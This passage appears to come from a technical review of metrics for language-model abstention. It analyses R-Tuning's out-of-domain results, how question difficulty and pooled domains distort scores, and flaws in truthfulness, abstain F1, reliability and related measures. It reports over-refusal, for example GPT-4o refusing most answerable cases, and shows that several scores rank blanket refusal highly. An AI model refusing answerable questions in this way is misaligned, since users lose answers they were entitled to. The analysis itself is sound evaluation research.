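| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 21.2% → 25.4% | 94.2% → 97.6% | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.06 → 0.02 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 26.8% → 31.1% | 90.4% → 87.0% | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.08 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 41.4% → 47.6% | 57.5% → 51.7% | 0.57 → 0.63 | 0.32 → 0.35 | 0.25 → 0.29 |

The refusal rate is most likely to mislead for OpenLLaMA-3B on ParaRel. *J* fell by more than in any other row, but the refusal rate rose by less than four points, which looks like stable behaviour. Harder questions added about 4 points to the rate, and refusing more known questions added 7.5. The model also answered more of the questions it didn't know, which subtracted almost 8 points and offset most of the increase.

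On MMLU, the out-of-domain subjects were easier for all three models, and *J* hardly changed. LLaMA-13B refused about 6 points fewer questions out-of-domain, and 1.5 of those points came from the change in the share of known questions. Its *J* rose by 0.04, small enough to be chance. But the models separated known from unknown questions much less well to begin with, so *J* had less room to fall. OpenLLaMA-3B refused almost all questions in both halves, whether known or unknown, and many of its "known" questions must have been lucky guesses.

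The ParaRel result depends on which model serves as the reference. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B in the ordinary way, on the correct answer to every training question. That version got 63.7% of the in-domain questions right and 43.4% of the out-of-domain ones, a gap of 20 points, compared with 3 for the base model. It had probably learned what kind of answer the training domains call for, which helps less in other domains.

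With this version as the reference, the known share accounts for almost 9 of the 16 points, and *J* falls only from 0.42 to 0.30. This assumes that the refusal-trained model gets the same questions right as the ordinary one. Discrimination falls with either reference, but harder questions could account for an eighth or a half of the extra refusals, depending on the reference.

### Why equal average difficulty is not enough

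Even if two test sets have the same known share, which makes the first term of the formula zero, the remaining difference may not be due to behaviour. *H* is an average over every known question, including those the model would get right every time and those it happened to get right once. If the new set contains more of the latter, *H* can fall without any change in how the model decides.

A hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model answers each question with a probability equal to its chance of getting it right. For example, it answers 90% of the questions that it has a 90% chance of getting right. It takes three tests on which it would get half the questions right.

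| Chance of a right answer | Known share | Refusal rate | *H* | *F* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on half the questions, 10% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 70% on half the questions, 30% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 50% on every question | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The model, the known share and the refusal rate are the same in each row. Only the spread of difficulty differs, and it lowers *J* from 0.64 to zero. On the third test the model cannot do any better, because it is equally likely to answer each question correctly and so has no basis for choosing which ones to refuse. A mix of very easy and very hard questions makes almost any model look as if it can tell which questions it can answer.

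Medical statisticians have studied this effect because doctors often use a risk model on patients unlike those it was built for. Their usual score is the c-statistic, which is the same as AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes. The review *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites a heart disease model whose c-statistic was about 0.05 higher for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. A group of 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds is easier to rank by risk than a group of people who are all about 60.

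In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) used a simulation to separate the effect of the spread of patients from the effect of model quality. They built a risk model on one simulated population and tested it on others. When they narrowed the spread of patients by a quarter and kept the true effect of the risk factor the same, the c-statistic fell from 0.92 to 0.88, even though the model was as correct as before.

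They then widened the spread by half and weakened the true effect of the risk factor by a third. The c-statistic stayed at 0.92, although the model now overestimated the effect. This second case is more worrying for tests of abstention, because researchers may be suspicious of a score that drops out-of-domain but are likely to take an unchanged score as proof of transfer.

Nieboer and colleagues recommend comparing the c-statistic with a benchmark, the value it would have on the new patients if all the model's predicted probabilities were correct. They calculate the benchmark by simulating outcomes from those probabilities. In the simulation with the wider spread, the c-statistic was unchanged at 0.92, and the problem showed up only in comparison with the benchmark of 0.96.

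They also tried it on real trials of patients with brain injuries. The model's c-statistic was 0.71 in the trial it came from, 0.68 in one new trial and 0.69 in another. The benchmarks for the new trials were 0.69 and 0.74, so the first drop came mainly from the patients being more alike, and the second from the model fitting the patients badly.

An evaluator could calculate the same benchmark for a language model that gives a confidence with every answer, but it would only be as accurate as those confidences. An overconfident model spreads its probabilities too widely, which makes the benchmark too high. A model that simply answers or refuses provides no probabilities for the calculation, so its test sets need to match in the spread of difficulty as well as the average.

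### Pooling domains

Difficulty also varies between subjects, and most published scores pool all the subjects in a test. AUROC, for example, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In a pooled test, the two answers usually come from different subjects, so the score mostly measures whether confidence is higher in subjects with easier questions.

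*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured an extreme case of this by having a model attempt each question several times. One certainty score had a pooled AUROC of 0.799. The AUROC was 0.801 for pairs of attempts at different questions, but only 0.583 for a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. The pooled figure hid this weakness because 99% of the pairs came from different questions. The score separated easy questions from hard ones well, but was only slightly better than chance at separating right from wrong attempts at the same question.

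Domains can have the same effect. The history and chemistry example in the previous section had a pooled *J* of 0.36, the same as LLaMA-7B on out-of-domain ParaRel, even though the model chose at random which questions to answer within each subject. If that model were tested on two new subjects where it would get half the questions right in each, and it still chose at random within each, its *J* would be zero. It would seem to have lost its discrimination out-of-domain, although in the first test it had only favored history questions over chemistry questions.

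ParaRel is particularly prone to this problem. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Zhang and colleagues' version of ParaRel and found that in many domains the model got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. This is partly because the answer key is incomplete. For example, it lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that gives either of those answers is marked wrong, which lowers its score on the whole "field of work" domain.

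Seo and colleagues then asked how well one could predict Llama 3's mistakes without any information about Llama 3. They trained a classifier on the output of a very small language model that represents the topic and form of a question but stores few facts. For comparison, they trained another classifier on Llama 3's internal activations. They also tested the probabilities Llama 3 gave to the first word of its answer when told to answer in one word. The table gives each method's AUROC on the two halves of ParaRel.

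| Basis for the prediction | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Llama 3's activations | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Llama 3's probabilities, one-word answers | 0.692 | 0.731 |

In-domain, the classifier that saw only the question did almost as well as the one that used Llama 3's activations. Out-of-domain, the question-only classifier was close to useless. Its accuracy was 55%, when always predicting that the model would answer correctly would have scored 60%. The activation classifier also did much worse out-of-domain, but its lead in AUROC roughly doubled, from 0.06 to 0.13. Seo and colleagues use this lead to estimate how much a method relies on the model's own knowledge. The estimate is rough, because AUROCs can't strictly be split into parts by subtraction. Still, the activation classifier's AUROC fell by 0.18, while the part that reflects the model's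 own knowledge probably did not fall at all.

The one-word probabilities support this reading. They carry little information about the topic, so they had less to lose when the topics changed, and they did slightly better out-of-domain. (The out-of-domain half was also a little easier for Llama 3, which got 60% of it right compared with 54% in-domain. For the older LLaMA models it was the harder half.)

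This makes the fall in *J* for R-Tuning harder to interpret. Replacement training on ParaRel gives a model thousands of examples in which some kinds of question nearly always lead to a refusal. Part of the in-domain *J* of 0.65 may have come from learning which kinds those were, and that part would disappear in new domains. The remaining 0.36 might reflect knowledge of individual facts or which of the 16 new domains looked difficult. Separate values of *H* and *F* for each domain would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues published only pooled figures.

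A simple remedy is to score each group separately and average the results. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, calculated AUROC separately for four sets of questions involving sound, images or both, and used the mean as their summary instead of the pooled value. The form of a question matters as well as its domain. On Mintaka, another set of factual questions, Llama 3 got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with a number as the answer, so a model could gain from recognising the form of a question even within one subject.

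When there are too many such groupings to separate, an evaluator can control for them statistically. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* modelled the chance of abstaining on each of 1,000 questions as a function of the model's confidence and the question's difficulty, which GPT-4o had rated 20 times. It also included a numerical representation of each question's meaning, to account for habits such as abstaining on certain topics. If confidence still predicts abstention after these controls, the model isn't just reacting to the type of question. The difficulty control works only to the extent that the same questions are hard for GPT-4o and the model under test. The ParaRel halves, which swapped order of difficulty between LLaMA and Llama 3, suggest that difficulty can vary between models.

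## What single scores hide

Papers on abstention usually report a single score computed from the counts of right, wrong and refused answers, rather than *H* and *F*. Most such scores depend on the model's refusal rate and the difficulty of the test as well as on the model's discrimination. Wen and colleagues express most of these scores in terms of one table of outcomes, and conclude that none is enough alone.

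Computing every score on the same data makes it easy to see what each one rewards. Suppose three models face the same 100 questions, and the reference model knows the answers to 40 of them. The first model refuses every question, the second refuses a random half, and the third also refuses half but discriminates, with *H* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.3. Any answer a model gives matches the reference model's.

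| | Known, answered (A) | Known, refused (B) | Unknown, answered (C) | Unknown, refused (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Refuses at random | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Discriminates | 32 | 8 | 18 | 42 |

With N = 100, the common scores come out as follows.

| Score | Formula | Always refuses | Refuses at random | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on unknown questions | D/(C + D) | 100% | 50% | 70% |
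| Selective accuracy, or reliable accuracy | A/(A + C) | undefined | 40% | 64% |
| Truthfulness | (A + B + D)/N | 100% | 70% | 82% |
| Reliability | coverage × truthfulness + (1 − coverage) × A/N | 0% | 45% | 57% |
| Truthful rate, or abstain accuracy | (A + D)/N | 60% | 50% | 74% |
| Abstain F1 | 2D/(2D + B + C) | 75% | 55% | 76% |
| Effective reliability | (A − C)/N | 0% | −10% | 14% |
| Honesty score | ½ [D/(C + D) + A/(A + B)] | 50% | 50% | 75% |
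| Average precision | mean precision over the right answers | 40% | 40% | 59% |
| Truthful Helpfulness Score | A/N − (C/N) × *k*/(1 − *k*) | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The model that refuses everything ranks first in two rows and almost ties for first in a third. The first two models should score the same, since neither can tell known questions from unknown ones, but they do so only on the honesty score, average precision and the Truthful Helpfulness Score.

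### Tests with nothing to answer

Papers usually report the first row as a refusal rate on questions that have no answer. Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on three sets of such questions. FalseQA has 2,365 questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats. NEC has 2,078 questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called Leogoteo. The unanswerable part of SelfAware has 1,032 questions. The R-Tuning models refused between 87% and 99% of the questions in each set. The untrained models refused 2% to 28%, even though their prompt explicitly allowed refusal, and models with ordinary fine-tuning refused 1% to 35%.

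So the training does produce refusals on questions unlike those it used. But these rates can't settle *H*, because the sets contain no questions the models know. For example, OpenLLaMA-3B with replacement training refused at least 98% of the questions in each of the three sets. After training on MMLU, it refused about 97% of the out-of-domain questions it knew and 98% of those it didn't. Any model that refuses nearly everything in this way would score very well on FalseQA.

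SelfAware also contains 2,337 answerable questions, which Zhang and colleagues left out. The refusal rate on those the base model could answer would have given an estimate of 1 − *H*.

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) tested both whether a model refuses questions it can't answer and whether it still answers those it can. They trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and built two test sets of 1,000 questions each. The first asks about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have read. The second contains questions the model had generated and could answer. One version of the trained model refused 87.3% of the first set and 5.1% of the second, a difference of 82 percentage points.

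That is much better evidence than either figure alone, but it probably overstates the model's ability to tell known questions from unknown ones. Questions about recent scientific papers look nothing like questions the model would generate, so the model could separate the two sets by topic. On ordinary search-engine questions, where known and unknown ones look alike, the same model refused 47.3% of the unknown questions and 12.2% of the known ones, a difference of only 0.35.

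### Scores that pay for refusing

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model's answers are correct. Selective accuracy, which Feng and colleagues call reliable accuracy, does show this, but it leaves out how many questions the model answered. A model that answered only one question out of a hundred and got it right would score 100%.

Truthfulness counts everything except wrong answers as a success, so refusing can never lower it. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports it alongside other scores for LLaMA 2-Chat 7B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 26.2% for truthfulness with no system prompt. With ten worked examples in the prompt, five of them refusals, the model refused far more often and its truthfulness rose to 65.5%, the highest in the paper's table. Its selective accuracy, the share of attempted answers that were correct, fell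 from 25.0% to 18.8%.

Xu and colleagues knew that truthfulness alone was not enough, so they combined it with accuracy in a reliability score. Their formula gives truthfulness more weight when the model answers a lot and accuracy more weight when it answers little. It simplifies to

reliability = coverage + share of all questions answered correctly − coverage²

If a model refuses at random, its reliability is coverage × (1 + *k* − coverage), where *k* is its reliability when it answers everything. The maximum is (1 + *k*)²/4, at a coverage of (1 + *k*)/2, and it is higher than *k* unless *k* is 1. On the invented questions, refusing a random 30% would raise reliability from 40% to 49%.

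This affects how to read the paper's main result. Xu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to favor refusals on questions outside the model's knowledge. The scores before and after training are below, along with the reliability that random refusal would have produced at the trained model's coverage.

| | Selective accuracy | Reliability | Reliability from random refusal |
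|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (in-domain) | 37.8% → 72.8% | 40.4 → 56.5 | 41.2 |
| GSM8K (out-of-domain) | 25.0% → 29.6% | 26.2 → 41.5 | 38.8 |

Reliability rose by about 16 points in-domain and 15 out-of-domain, which looks like almost perfect transfer. But random refusal would have supplied less than one point of the first gain and almost 13 points of the second. (GSM8K was also out-of-domain only in a weak sense. The training used GSM8K questions, but without their answers.)

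### Abstain accuracy and abstain F1

Abstain accuracy counts a decision as correct if the model answers a question correctly or refuses one it would have got wrong. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, call the same measure the truthful rate. They treat a question as known only if the untrained model answers it correctly in all ten attempts.

Feng and colleagues describe abstain accuracy as independent of how well the model performs on the underlying questions. It isn't. Written out, it is

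abstain accuracy = *kH* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *F*)

A model that refuses everything scores 1 − *k*, and one that answers everything scores *k*, so either can score well on the right test set. Feng and colleagues' results include two examples, both from a method that asks a model how likely its answer is to be right and refuses if that likelihood is below a threshold. The published scores are enough to reconstruct the two-by-two table.

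| | Coverage | *H* | *F* | Abstain accuracy | Abstain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on MMLU | 99% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.690 | 0.006 |
| Mistral-7B on Knowledge Crosswords | 4% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.705 | 0.825 |

ChatGPT answered nearly every question on a test where it could get about 70% right. Mistral was given a set of multi-step puzzles, of which it could solve about 27%, and refused nearly every one. Both made the right choice between answering and refusing about 70% of the time, even though neither was more likely to answer the questions it could get right.

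The last column gives abstain F1 for the same behaviour. This score combines the share of refusals that fall on unknown questions with the share of unknown questions that the model refuses. Correct answers to known questions don't enter the formula, which is why ChatGPT gets almost nothing and Mistral gets 0.825. Refusing every puzzle would have scored slightly higher, at 0.84.

A model can have a high F1 for detecting unanswerable questions and still refuse many that it should answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered questions and their supporting passages so that some no longer had a reliable answer. On its single-passage test, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the flawed cases and had a high F1 for detecting them, but it also refused more than 60% of the cases it should have answered. About two thirds of the cases call for a refusal, so a model that refused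 every case would have an F1 of 0.80. GPT-4o's error rates imply an F1 of about 0.85 at most.

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) proposed effective reliability for questions about images, to penalize a wrong answer more than an abstention. Feng and colleagues use a version with the same points as TruthRL's rewards, +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. As Llama 3's results on Natural Questions showed, such points are a poor measure of discrimination because any random refusal raises the score when *k* is below one half. Mistral's effective reliability on Knowledge Crosswords was −0.023. On the same puzzles, a model trained to abstain refused every question, which Feng and colleagues attributed to an imbalance in the training examples, most of which called for a refusal. They printed a dash in place of its scores, but the formula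 would have given it zero, a higher score than Mistral's.

These problems get worse on harder tests. Suppose the discriminating model keeps its *H* of 0.8 and *F* of 0.3, but the reference model knows only 20 of the 100 questions.

| Score | Discriminates, 40 known | Discriminates, 20 known | Always refuses, 20 known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective accuracy | 64% | 40% | undefined |
| Truthfulness | 82% | 76% | 100% |
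| Reliability | 57% | 40% | 0% |
| Abstain accuracy | 74% | 72% | 80% |
| Abstain F1 | 76% | 80% | 89% |
| Effective reliability | 14% | −8% | 0% |
| Honesty score | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Average precision | 59% | 36% | 20% |
| Truthful Helpfulness Score | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The model's choices have not changed, but only the honesty score stays the same. Abstain F1 rises, and most of the other scores fall. On the harder set, abstain accuracy, abstain F1 and effective reliability all rank the model that refuses everything above the one that abstains selectively. This makes them least suitable for out-of-domain tests that are harder than the training domain.

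### Average precision

Zhang and colleagues used average precision as their main score for the padding form of R-Tuning, in which the model answers every question and then labels its answer as sure or unsure. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, calculates the fraction of answers so far that are right at each right answer, and averages those fractions. If the sorted answers are right, wrong, right, right and wrong, the fractions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and average precision is 0.81.

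The score depends only on how answers rank by confidence, with no threshold, so it doesn't measure whether a model responds "I am unsure" too often. In the invented example, each model has two levels of confidence, high for the questions it answers and low for the ones it refuses. The calculation groups answers with equal confidence.

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the same as the model's accuracy, because the expected share of right answers above any cut in a randomly ordered list equals the overall share. The score for a random ranking is therefore lower on harder tests.

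These are the out-of-domain results from the experiments that split a single dataset, with the ordinarily fine-tuned model's accuracy on all questions for comparison.

| Dataset and model | R-Tuning, average precision | Ordinary tuning, average precision | Ordinary tuning, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 38.7 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 74.6 | 78.1 | 43.4 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 77.3 | 64.1 | 41.8 |
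| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.8 | 26.1 | 23.9 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 68.7 | 66.4 | 38.6 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 77.4 | 67.4 | 51.2 |

R-Tuning scores higher than ordinary tuning in four of the six rows. Ordinary tuning scores higher for OpenLLaMA-3B on MMLU, where both scores are close to a random ranking, and for LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, where it leads by 3.5 points. The second case is more informative. The ordinarily tuned model had never seen an "I am unsure" label, yet it ranked its answers in an unfamiliar domain better than the model trained to express doubt, so its score of 78 did not come from abstention training.

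For LLaMA-13B, R-Tuning has a large advantage on both datasets, 13 points on ParaRel and 10 on MMLU, but part of it may come from giving better answers. Zhang and colleagues report both average precision and accuracy for the version of R-Tuning that sorts training questions by how much the model's replies vary. On out-of-domain ParaRel, this version had an average precision of 80.9 and an accuracy of 48.4%, compared with 69.1 and 40.8% for a model with ordinary tuning and a vote over ten attempts. The gap in average precision is almost 12 points, but ranking each model's answers at random would already have produced a gap of nearly 8, because the average precision of a random ranking is roughly the model's accuracy.

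Zhang and colleagues trained three models on five datasets and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval-QA, where R-Tuning led by 1.7, 1.0 and 4.6 points in order of model size. Those leads are part of the evidence for calling refusal a "meta-skill", but the first two are small enough that a slight improvement in the model's accuracy could explain them.

Comparisons between domains are harder still. For LLaMA-7B with ordinary tuning, average precision on ParaRel fell from 93.3 in-domain to 78.1 out-of-domain, while accuracy fell from 63.7% to 43.4%. Subtracting accuracy from average precision gives the model's lead over a random ranking, which grew from 30 points to 35. Dividing that lead by its maximum possible value gives a share that shrank from 82% to 61%. Both corrections are reasonable, but they give opposite results. On MMLU, the out-of-domain subjects were easier, and the average precision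 of R-Tuning rose from 68.9 to 77.4 for LLaMA-13B. This rise does not show that the model had become better at recognising its own errors outside its training subjects.

### Four constructed models

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* uses counterexamples to criticise nearly all of these scores. It starts from a model, M0, that answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, and describes four ways training could change it.

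| | 50 questions M0 got right | 50 questions M0 got wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 30 right, 10 wrong, 10 refused | 0 right, 10 wrong, 40 refused | 30 right, 20 wrong, 50 refused |
| M2 | 25 right, 10 wrong, 15 refused | 5 right, 5 wrong, 40 refused | 30 right, 15 wrong, 55 refused |
| M3 | 50 right | 50 refused | 50 right, 0 wrong, 50 refused |
| M4 | 50 right | 50 right | 100 right |

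The paper ranks the models from M1, the worst, to M4, the best. M2 beats M1 because it has as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. By the paper's calculations, seven existing scores rank M1 above M2. Five of those calculations are wrong because they assume that whenever a model answered a question M0 knew, it answered correctly. M1 and M2 each got ten of those questions wrong, and counting their actual answers changes the result.

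| Score | M1 and M2, as published | M1 and M2, from their own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable accuracy | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.60, 0.67 |
| Effective reliability | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.15 |
| Abstain accuracy, truthful rate | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| Abstain F1 | 0.80, 0.76 | 0.73, 0.73 |
| Honesty score | 0.800, 0.794 | 0.800, 0.794 |
| Reliability | 0.550, 0.548 | 0.550, 0.548 |

Two of the scores now rank M2 higher, and three don't distinguish the models. The objection still applies to the last two rows, and it is most serious for reliability. M1's totals differ from M2's only by five wrong answers in place of five refusals, yet M1 gets the higher reliability score. When coverage is below one half, an additional wrong answer raises reliability under this formula.

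M1 answers 40 of the 50 questions that M0 knew and 10 of the 50 it didn't, so *J* is 0.6. M2 answers 35 and 10, so *J* is 0.5. M1 is better at choosing what to refuse, judged by what M0 knew, but M2 makes up for this by giving five right answers that M0 could not. Someone picking a model to use should prefer M2. Someone studying whether abstention transfers has reason to prefer M1, so an honesty score that ranks M1 first is not necessarily flawed.

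The paper also objects that average precision covers only the questions a model answers, so a model could score highly by refusing almost everything and getting a few easy questions right. This objection doesn't apply to R-Tuning's average precision, because the padding model answers every question and all of its answers go into the ranking. A model that gave five confident right answers and could only guess at the other 95 would score little more than its accuracy.

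But M3 and M4 do both get an average precision of 1, although M4 knows twice as much. Suppose an evaluator makes M3 answer the 50 questions it refused, and it gets them all wrong with low confidence. Its right answers still rank first, so its average precision is 1. M4 also gets 1 because it has no wrong answers to misplace. Neither average precision nor the honesty score shows this difference in knowledge, which is a real limitation for anyone who wants one number for the whole model, though it is closer to a virtue in a measure of discrimination.

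### Getting back to *J*

Yang and colleagues built the honesty score from two parts. Prudence is the share of refusals among questions that the model got right neither before nor after training. Over-conservativeness is the share of refusals among questions it got right before. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. If training changes no answers, prudence is 1 − *F* and over-conservativeness is 1 − *H*, so

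honesty score = (1 + *J*)/2

This score is balanced accuracy under another name, which is why the untrained model in the TriviaQA test, which never refused, scored exactly 50. The best trained version scored 75.9, which sounds closer to perfect than the equivalent *J* of 0.52. The score has the same weaknesses as *J*, including sensitivity to the threshold and to the spread of question difficulty, but it doesn't depend on the share of questions the model knows.

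The Truthful Helpfulness Score is the replacement that *Utilize the Flow* proposes. The paper plots each model as a point, with its share of right answers on one axis and its share of wrong answers on the other. The score is based on the area of the triangle between the origin, the untrained model and the trained model, scaled so that a model with every answer right gets 1. In algebra, that is

score = right − wrong × (base right / base wrong)

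The second term is the share of right answers that the untrained model would have left if it refused at random until it made as many errors as the trained model. So the score counts right answers beyond what blanket refusal would keep, which is a good idea. When the untrained model answers everything and training changes no answers, right is *kH*, wrong is (1 − *k*)*F*, and the ratio is *k*/(1 − *k*). Substituting gives

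score = *kH* − (1 − *k*)*F* × *k*/(1 − *k*) = *k*(*H* − *F*) = *kJ*

Blanket refusal scores zero at any coverage. If a model gives no new right answers, its score can be at most *k*, which is lower on harder sets, so the score shrinks there even if discrimination stays the same. To compare domains, one should divide the score by the base accuracy.

CRaFT, the paper's own training method, is an example. It uses refusal labels only for questions that the model is uncertain about and that a short trial round of training doesn't help it answer. The arrows run from the in-domain set to the out-of-domain set.

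| Model and datasets | Base accuracy | Truthful Helpfulness Score | Score divided by base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, TriviaQA → Natural Questions | 54.0% → 29.3% | 23.3 → 6.5 | 0.43 → 0.22 |
| Llama 2, MMLU → ARC-Challenge | 45.6% → 53.9% | 12.5 → 12.6 | 0.27 → 0.23 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA → Natural Questions | 66.8% → 40.3% | 21.5 → 0.4 | 0.32 → 0.01 |
| Llama 3, MMLU → ARC-Challenge | 66.8% → 80.6% | 34.0 → 21.4 | 0.51 → 0.27 |

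In the first row, the published score falls by almost three quarters and the corrected score by half. If *J* had stayed at 0.43, the harder questions alone would have lowered the published score to 12.6, so they account for most of its fall. In the second row, the published score looks stable only because ARC-Challenge's easier questions offset a slight drop in discrimination. For Llama 3 on Natural Questions, the correction does not change the conclusion, because there was almost no discrimination left to rescale.

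Dividing the Truthful Helpfulness Score by base accuracy gives *J* only if training doesn't change the model's answers. The same paper fine-tuned Llama 3 on MMLU with no refusals in the training data. That model answered every test question, 69.5% of them correctly, up from 66.8%, and scored 8.0 on Truthful Helpfulness. Dividing that score by base accuracy gives a *J* of 0.12, although the model never refused a question.

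## Accuracy-coverage curves and the areas under them

Most of the scores in the previous section measure a model only at the threshold it uses. An accuracy-coverage curve shows its performance at every threshold. As with the ROC curve, a stricter threshold only moves the model along the curve, while better discrimination raises the curve.

### Drawing the curve

An evaluator makes the model answer every question, records a confidence for each answer and sorts the answers from most to least confident. The confidence threshold starts high enough that only the top answer passes, then drops to let in one more answer at a time. Each step adds a point to the curve, showing the coverage so far and the accuracy of the answers let in.

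| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.93 | right | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 30% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.84 | right | 40% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.76 | right | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.61 | right | 70% | 71% | 86% |
| 0.52 | wrong | 80% | 63% | 75% |
| 0.40 | right | 90% | 67% | 67% |
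| 0.33 | wrong | 100% | 60% | 60% |

The model gets six of the ten questions right, so the curve ends at 60% accuracy when it answers everything. Random refusal gives a flat line at 60% on average. The best possible ranking puts all six right answers first, so accuracy stays at 100% until coverage reaches 60%, then falls as wrong answers are added.

The left end of the curve is jagged because it depends on very few answers. Confidence affects the curve only by setting the order of the answers, so halving every confidence would leave the curve unchanged.

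Many papers instead plot selective risk, which turns the same curve upside down. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that was wrong on 29% of all images but only 6% of the half it was most confident about.

### Curves for models that only say "I don't know"

The padding form of R-Tuning produces a curve, but the replacement form only one point. To get more points from it, an evaluator needs answers to the refused questions and a way to rank all the questions by how likely the model was to refuse them.

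Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, first run the test with refusal allowed, then repeat only the refused questions with a prompt that requires an answer. This gives them an answer to every question. The method assumes that a forced answer is as accurate as one the model would have volunteered, which may not hold after heavy training on "I don't know".

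One way to rank the questions is by the probability of a refusal. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to open each reply with one of two markers, one for refusals and one for answers. By varying how probable the refusal marker had to be before the model refused, they traced a curve of justified against mistaken refusals from one model. Their test included safety refusals as well as abstention. The method assumes that the marker determines whether the rest of the reply is a refusal, which Jain and colleagues note is not guaranteed. For a model trained on sixteen differently worded refusals, the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all sixteen. Evaluators can't get these probabilities from some commercial models.

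Another way to measure confidence is to ask each question many times and count the refusals. This needs only the model's text, but twenty attempts allow only 21 levels of confidence, and questions the model always refuses are all tied. It also assumes that the randomness in a model's sampling reflects its uncertainty. Pan and colleagues found that three measures of confidence disagreed on Qwen3-32B. Only the measure based on repeated sampling revealed the overconfidence visible in the model's refusals.

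An evaluator can also state a penalty for errors in the prompt. As with TruthRL's rewards, the penalty implies a threshold. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal nothing and an error costs *m* points, answering pays when

*p* > *m*/(1 + *m*)

where *p* is the chance of being right. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and each gives one point on the curve. This assumes that the model can estimate *p* and will act on the penalty. The evidence on stated confidence thresholds, described earlier, is mixed. One check is whether the model still answers, under a light penalty, the questions it answered under a heavy one. If it often doesn't, the prompts are doing more than moving a threshold.

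Pan and colleagues estimate the whole relationship between refusal and error from a single point. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a question's chance of being refused and its chance of being answered wrongly. They calculate it from one two-by-two table by assuming that the two chances are linked as jointly normal variables would be (a Gaussian copula). If that assumption holds, cautious and bold prompts should give the same index. Across five models on SimpleQA, the relative change between the most and least cautious prompts averaged only +0.07, but it was −0.19 for one Qwen model and +0.42 for Gemma-3-12B. A curve drawn from one point could therefore be badly wrong for a particular model.

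### Four ways to summarise a curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Excess AURC, which Geifman and colleagues introduced, subtracts the AURC of the best possible ranking of the same answers. On a large test with error rate *r*, that lowest AURC is about *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*).

The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 17 of them, so AUROC is 0.71.

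*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) introduced the newest of the four, AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. Generalized risk is the number of wrong answers the user receives, divided by the number of all questions instead of only the answered ones.

| Measure | The ten questions | Random refusal | Best possible ranking |
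|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.251 | 0.400 | 0.113 |
| Excess AURC | 0.138 | 0.287 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.708 | 0.500 | 1 |
| AUGRC | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.080 |

AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2

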